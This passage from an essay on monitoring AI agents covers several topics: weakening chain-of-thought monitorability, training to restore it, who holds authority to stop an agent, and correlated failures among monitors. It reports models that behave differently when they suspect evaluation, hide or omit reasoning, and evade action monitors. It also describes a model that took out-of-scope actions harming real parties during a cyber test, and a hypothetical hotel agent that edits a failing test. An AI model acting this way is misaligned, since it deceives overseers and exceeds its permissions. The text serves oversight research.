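where the first rate is the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches and the second is the share of innocent runs that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. Flagging everything scores 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.25. The monitor in the paper was GPT-5 Thinking, and a better or worse reader could have produced different scores from the same text.

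If misbehaviour is rare, even a monitor with a high score will raise mostly false alarms. The same is true of classifiers for dangerous requests.

### What weakened in 2026

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The evidence comes from the institute's tests of frontier models before release, and some of the changes came faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected.

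凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests of how well models solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems earlier models in the tests could solve. The result suggests that models could do more planning without leaving any text to monitor, though solving a mathematics problem isn't the same as planning something harmful.

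In another test, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do on request, and the institute has no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use. In simulated tests, recent models also succeeded more often than earlier ones at getting past monitors that saw only their actions.

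Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In 96% of runs of one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored. A monitor's test score may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works outside tests.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how different parts of a model's development affected two proxies for monitorability: how capable the model is without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

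Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, affected the first proxy. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ))

where *p*(*w*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity could do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve control over the chain of thought.

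The finding about perplexity is more troubling because pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so a developer can't avoid the side effect without giving up a main source of progress. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity makes chains of thought harder to monitor, and urges all the leading companies to publish how the two are related in their own models.

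The finding about reinforcement learning is less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that more training after pretraining made them worse at it. The kind of training may explain the difference. OpenAI also calls both proxies imperfect, since a model that could work silently may still write its reasoning down. But a more direct measure fell too. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

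### Can training restore what it removes?

*Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, monitoring the chain of thought will very probably be unable to do the job that OpenAI now gives it, and argues that the company has no promising backup. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, offer some evidence against this pessimism. They add a stage of training that rewards a model if its reasoning is informative about its output. The quantity they use is mutual information:

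*I* = *H*(output) − *H*(output | reasoning)

Here *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the hotel's agent edits the test in half of its runs, someone who hasn't read its reasoning has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will edit the test. The mutual information is 1 bit if the reasoning always reveals which it will do, and zero if the reasoning reads the same either way. The method needs no labels or monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a monitor.

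The researchers tested this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case because training had compressed it. Monitorability improved in all three. In other models, whose reasoning had not been degraded, monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses.

So developers can probably make such models partly easier to monitor again. But none of the three models had become harder to monitor through better pretraining, the cause that worries draganover. The method may make a capable model write more informative text without reducing what it can do when it writes nothing.

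### The inspection points that internalisation removes

A scaffold like Reflexion has a natural place for a check after each failed attempt. It prompts the model to explain what went wrong, and the explanation passes through ordinary code before the next attempt begins. That code can save the explanation, show it to a person or stop the run.

When a reasoning model has learned to criticise itself, the criticism appears within a long chain of thought. A monitor can still read it, but the scaffold's code has no marker for where the criticism ends and the revision begins. The scaffold usually regains control only when the model calls a tool or finishes. If the developer also trains the model to produce the corrected attempt at once, as in Experiential Reinforcement Learning, the model no longer writes out a criticism that a monitor could read.

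An orchestrator's log remains useful despite all of this, provided the agent still needs tools or helpers. It can show which agent received which instruction, what each agent asked to do, what results came back and when the plan changed. In the hotel example, it would show four edits to the same function followed by an edit to the test. An overseer could find that pattern suspicious without seeing the model's reasoning.

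Some log entries are more trustworthy than others. A test failure recorded by the scaffold's code doesn't depend on the model's opinion, but an orchestrator model's note in its progress ledger that the team is doing well may repeat the team's mistake. Because a log that the agent can edit will be least reliable when an overseer most needs it, the agent mustn't have edit access.

In 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's cybersecurity skills by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Investigators could read the transcripts of those nine runs to examine what it had done.

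Explaining why the model had done so was harder. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

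The reasoning here was readable but misleading, and a monitor that accepted the justification would have dismissed the action as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. The model's direct answers also suggest that information about harm can exist somewhere in the system without controlling what the system does.

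### Who should have the authority to stop or redirect?

Monitoring becomes meta-management only when something can act on what the monitor finds. The authority to act could belong to the model, the scaffold's code, a second model or a person.

The model has the earliest access to its own reasoning and can change its method immediately, but it is also the component whose judgement may have failed. Sloman's design for a human mind gives meta-management control over how easily alarms can interrupt. That makes sense for a person who needs to concentrate, but in an agent it would let the system under supervision decide how much supervision to accept. It is reasonable to let a model redirect its own thinking and ask for help without also letting it refuse interruptions from its overseers.

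The scaffold's code is at the other extreme. A rule that forbids edits to test files will stop the hotel's agent however persuasive its reasons are. But the rule applies whether or not the test is wrong, so it will also block a correct repair. Code is good at enforcing limits that people can specify in advance, such as which files an agent may change and how much it may spend.

A second model can evaluate the agent's reasons. It might detect that the agent has never explained why −28 nights would be correct, block the edit and tell the agent to check how the calendar works. But the second model costs money to run, and it can make the same errors as the agent.

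A person can question the task itself, for instance by asking the hotel whether the agent should have access to live bills at all. But someone reading 250 words a minute needs 200 minutes to read 50,000 words of an agent's reasoning, and the agent may have finished by then. UK AISI describes monitoring as a way to trigger either automated safeguards or human review, which lets people focus on the cases that seem to need it.

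*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident of its own and committed to three changes before resuming them. It tightened control over internet access, introduced monitoring of tests while they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests. People decided to pause and resume the tests, while the new monitoring could catch problems that develop too quickly for a committee to handle.

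Stopping an agent takes less knowledge than redirecting it, so the authority to stop can be shared more widely. An alarm needs only to recognise a dangerous pattern, whereas a useful redirection depends on a diagnosis. One workable arrangement would let code, a second model or a person stop the hotel's agent, let the second model suggest a different method, and leave it to a person to restart the agent or give it new permissions. The cost is more false alarms. If three independent monitors each wrongly stop 1% of harmless runs, together they stop

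1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

and someone has to review every one of them.

### Monitors that watch one another

A single monitor with the authority to stop an agent is also a single point of failure. Kennedy's software protection system was designed to address this problem by having monitors watch one another. Sloman calls this mutual meta-management, and explains that after training each monitor could also detect anomalies in its own behaviour. The idea came partly from animal immune systems, though he doesn't claim that any natural system works this way.

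For the hotel, one monitor could read the agent's reasoning while another checks its file changes. Each would also check that the other is still running, still has its original instructions and responds sensibly to planted examples of misbehaviour. If an error in the scaffold cut the first monitor off from the agent's reasoning, the second could raise an alarm.

Kennedy's monitors could also restore one another's original code, but this is harder to apply to language models. A scaffold can restart a language model monitor with a fresh context and its original instructions, which would help if the monitor had read something misleading. But if the fault is in the original weights, the restarted monitor will still have it.

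Shared weights also weaken the protection that comes from having several monitors. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, all three miss

0.1³ = 0.1%

of harmful actions. Now suppose that they run on the same model, and that 5% of harmful actions exploit a blind spot that training gave all of them. To keep each monitor's overall rate at 10%, let each miss about 5.3% of the remaining actions independently. All three then miss

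0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%

which is about 50 times as many. A fourth or a hundredth monitor with the same weights could never bring this below 5%. The mutual checks wouldn't help either, because each monitor would regard the others' silence about those actions as normal.

Copies of one model can protect against faults that affect only one of them, such as a crash or a misleading document in one copy's context. They share any flaw from training, so guarding against that requires monitors that work differently. A second company's model may help, though models from different companies also share many errors. A rule in code, a probe and a person who samples the logs are less likely to fail on the same case.

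### Which conclusions need the three layers?

Most of the advice about monitoring doesn't depend on Sloman's schema. The measurements of declining monitorability don't involve layers, and the argument for varied monitors is based on probability. An overseer can keep a log out of the agent's reach without deciding which of the agent's processes are deliberative.

A chain of thought can be useful to a monitor even if it isn't deliberation, because the text only has to predict the agent's action, not cause it. If the hotel's agent decides to edit the test and only then writes a rationalisation that mentions the edit, the monitor can still block the edit. Conversely, written reasoning can determine an action but omit the fact that would have alarmed the monitor.

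If an overseer edits an agent's written reasoning, replacing "it would be easier to change the test" with "the test is correct", the edit will alter what the agent does only if the written reasoning has some control over the choice. If it doesn't, the overseer has to block the action or intervene in the model's internal state. Herd hopes both to read agents and to steer them through language, and steering depends on that control much more than reading does.

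Sloman's separation of management from meta-management also affects what a developer can claim about an agent. A company can't show that its agent is safe to leave alone for a day just by having a critic review every finished change, because nothing supervises how the agent reasons in the meantime.

According to 凤凰网, UK AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. Long reasoning is easier to catch if the model has to write it down, and how much it has to write down depends on how many steps it can take in a forward pass, without producing text. A developer who replaces an ordinary transformer with a looped one would have to test that limit again, even if the diagram of the agent stayed the same.
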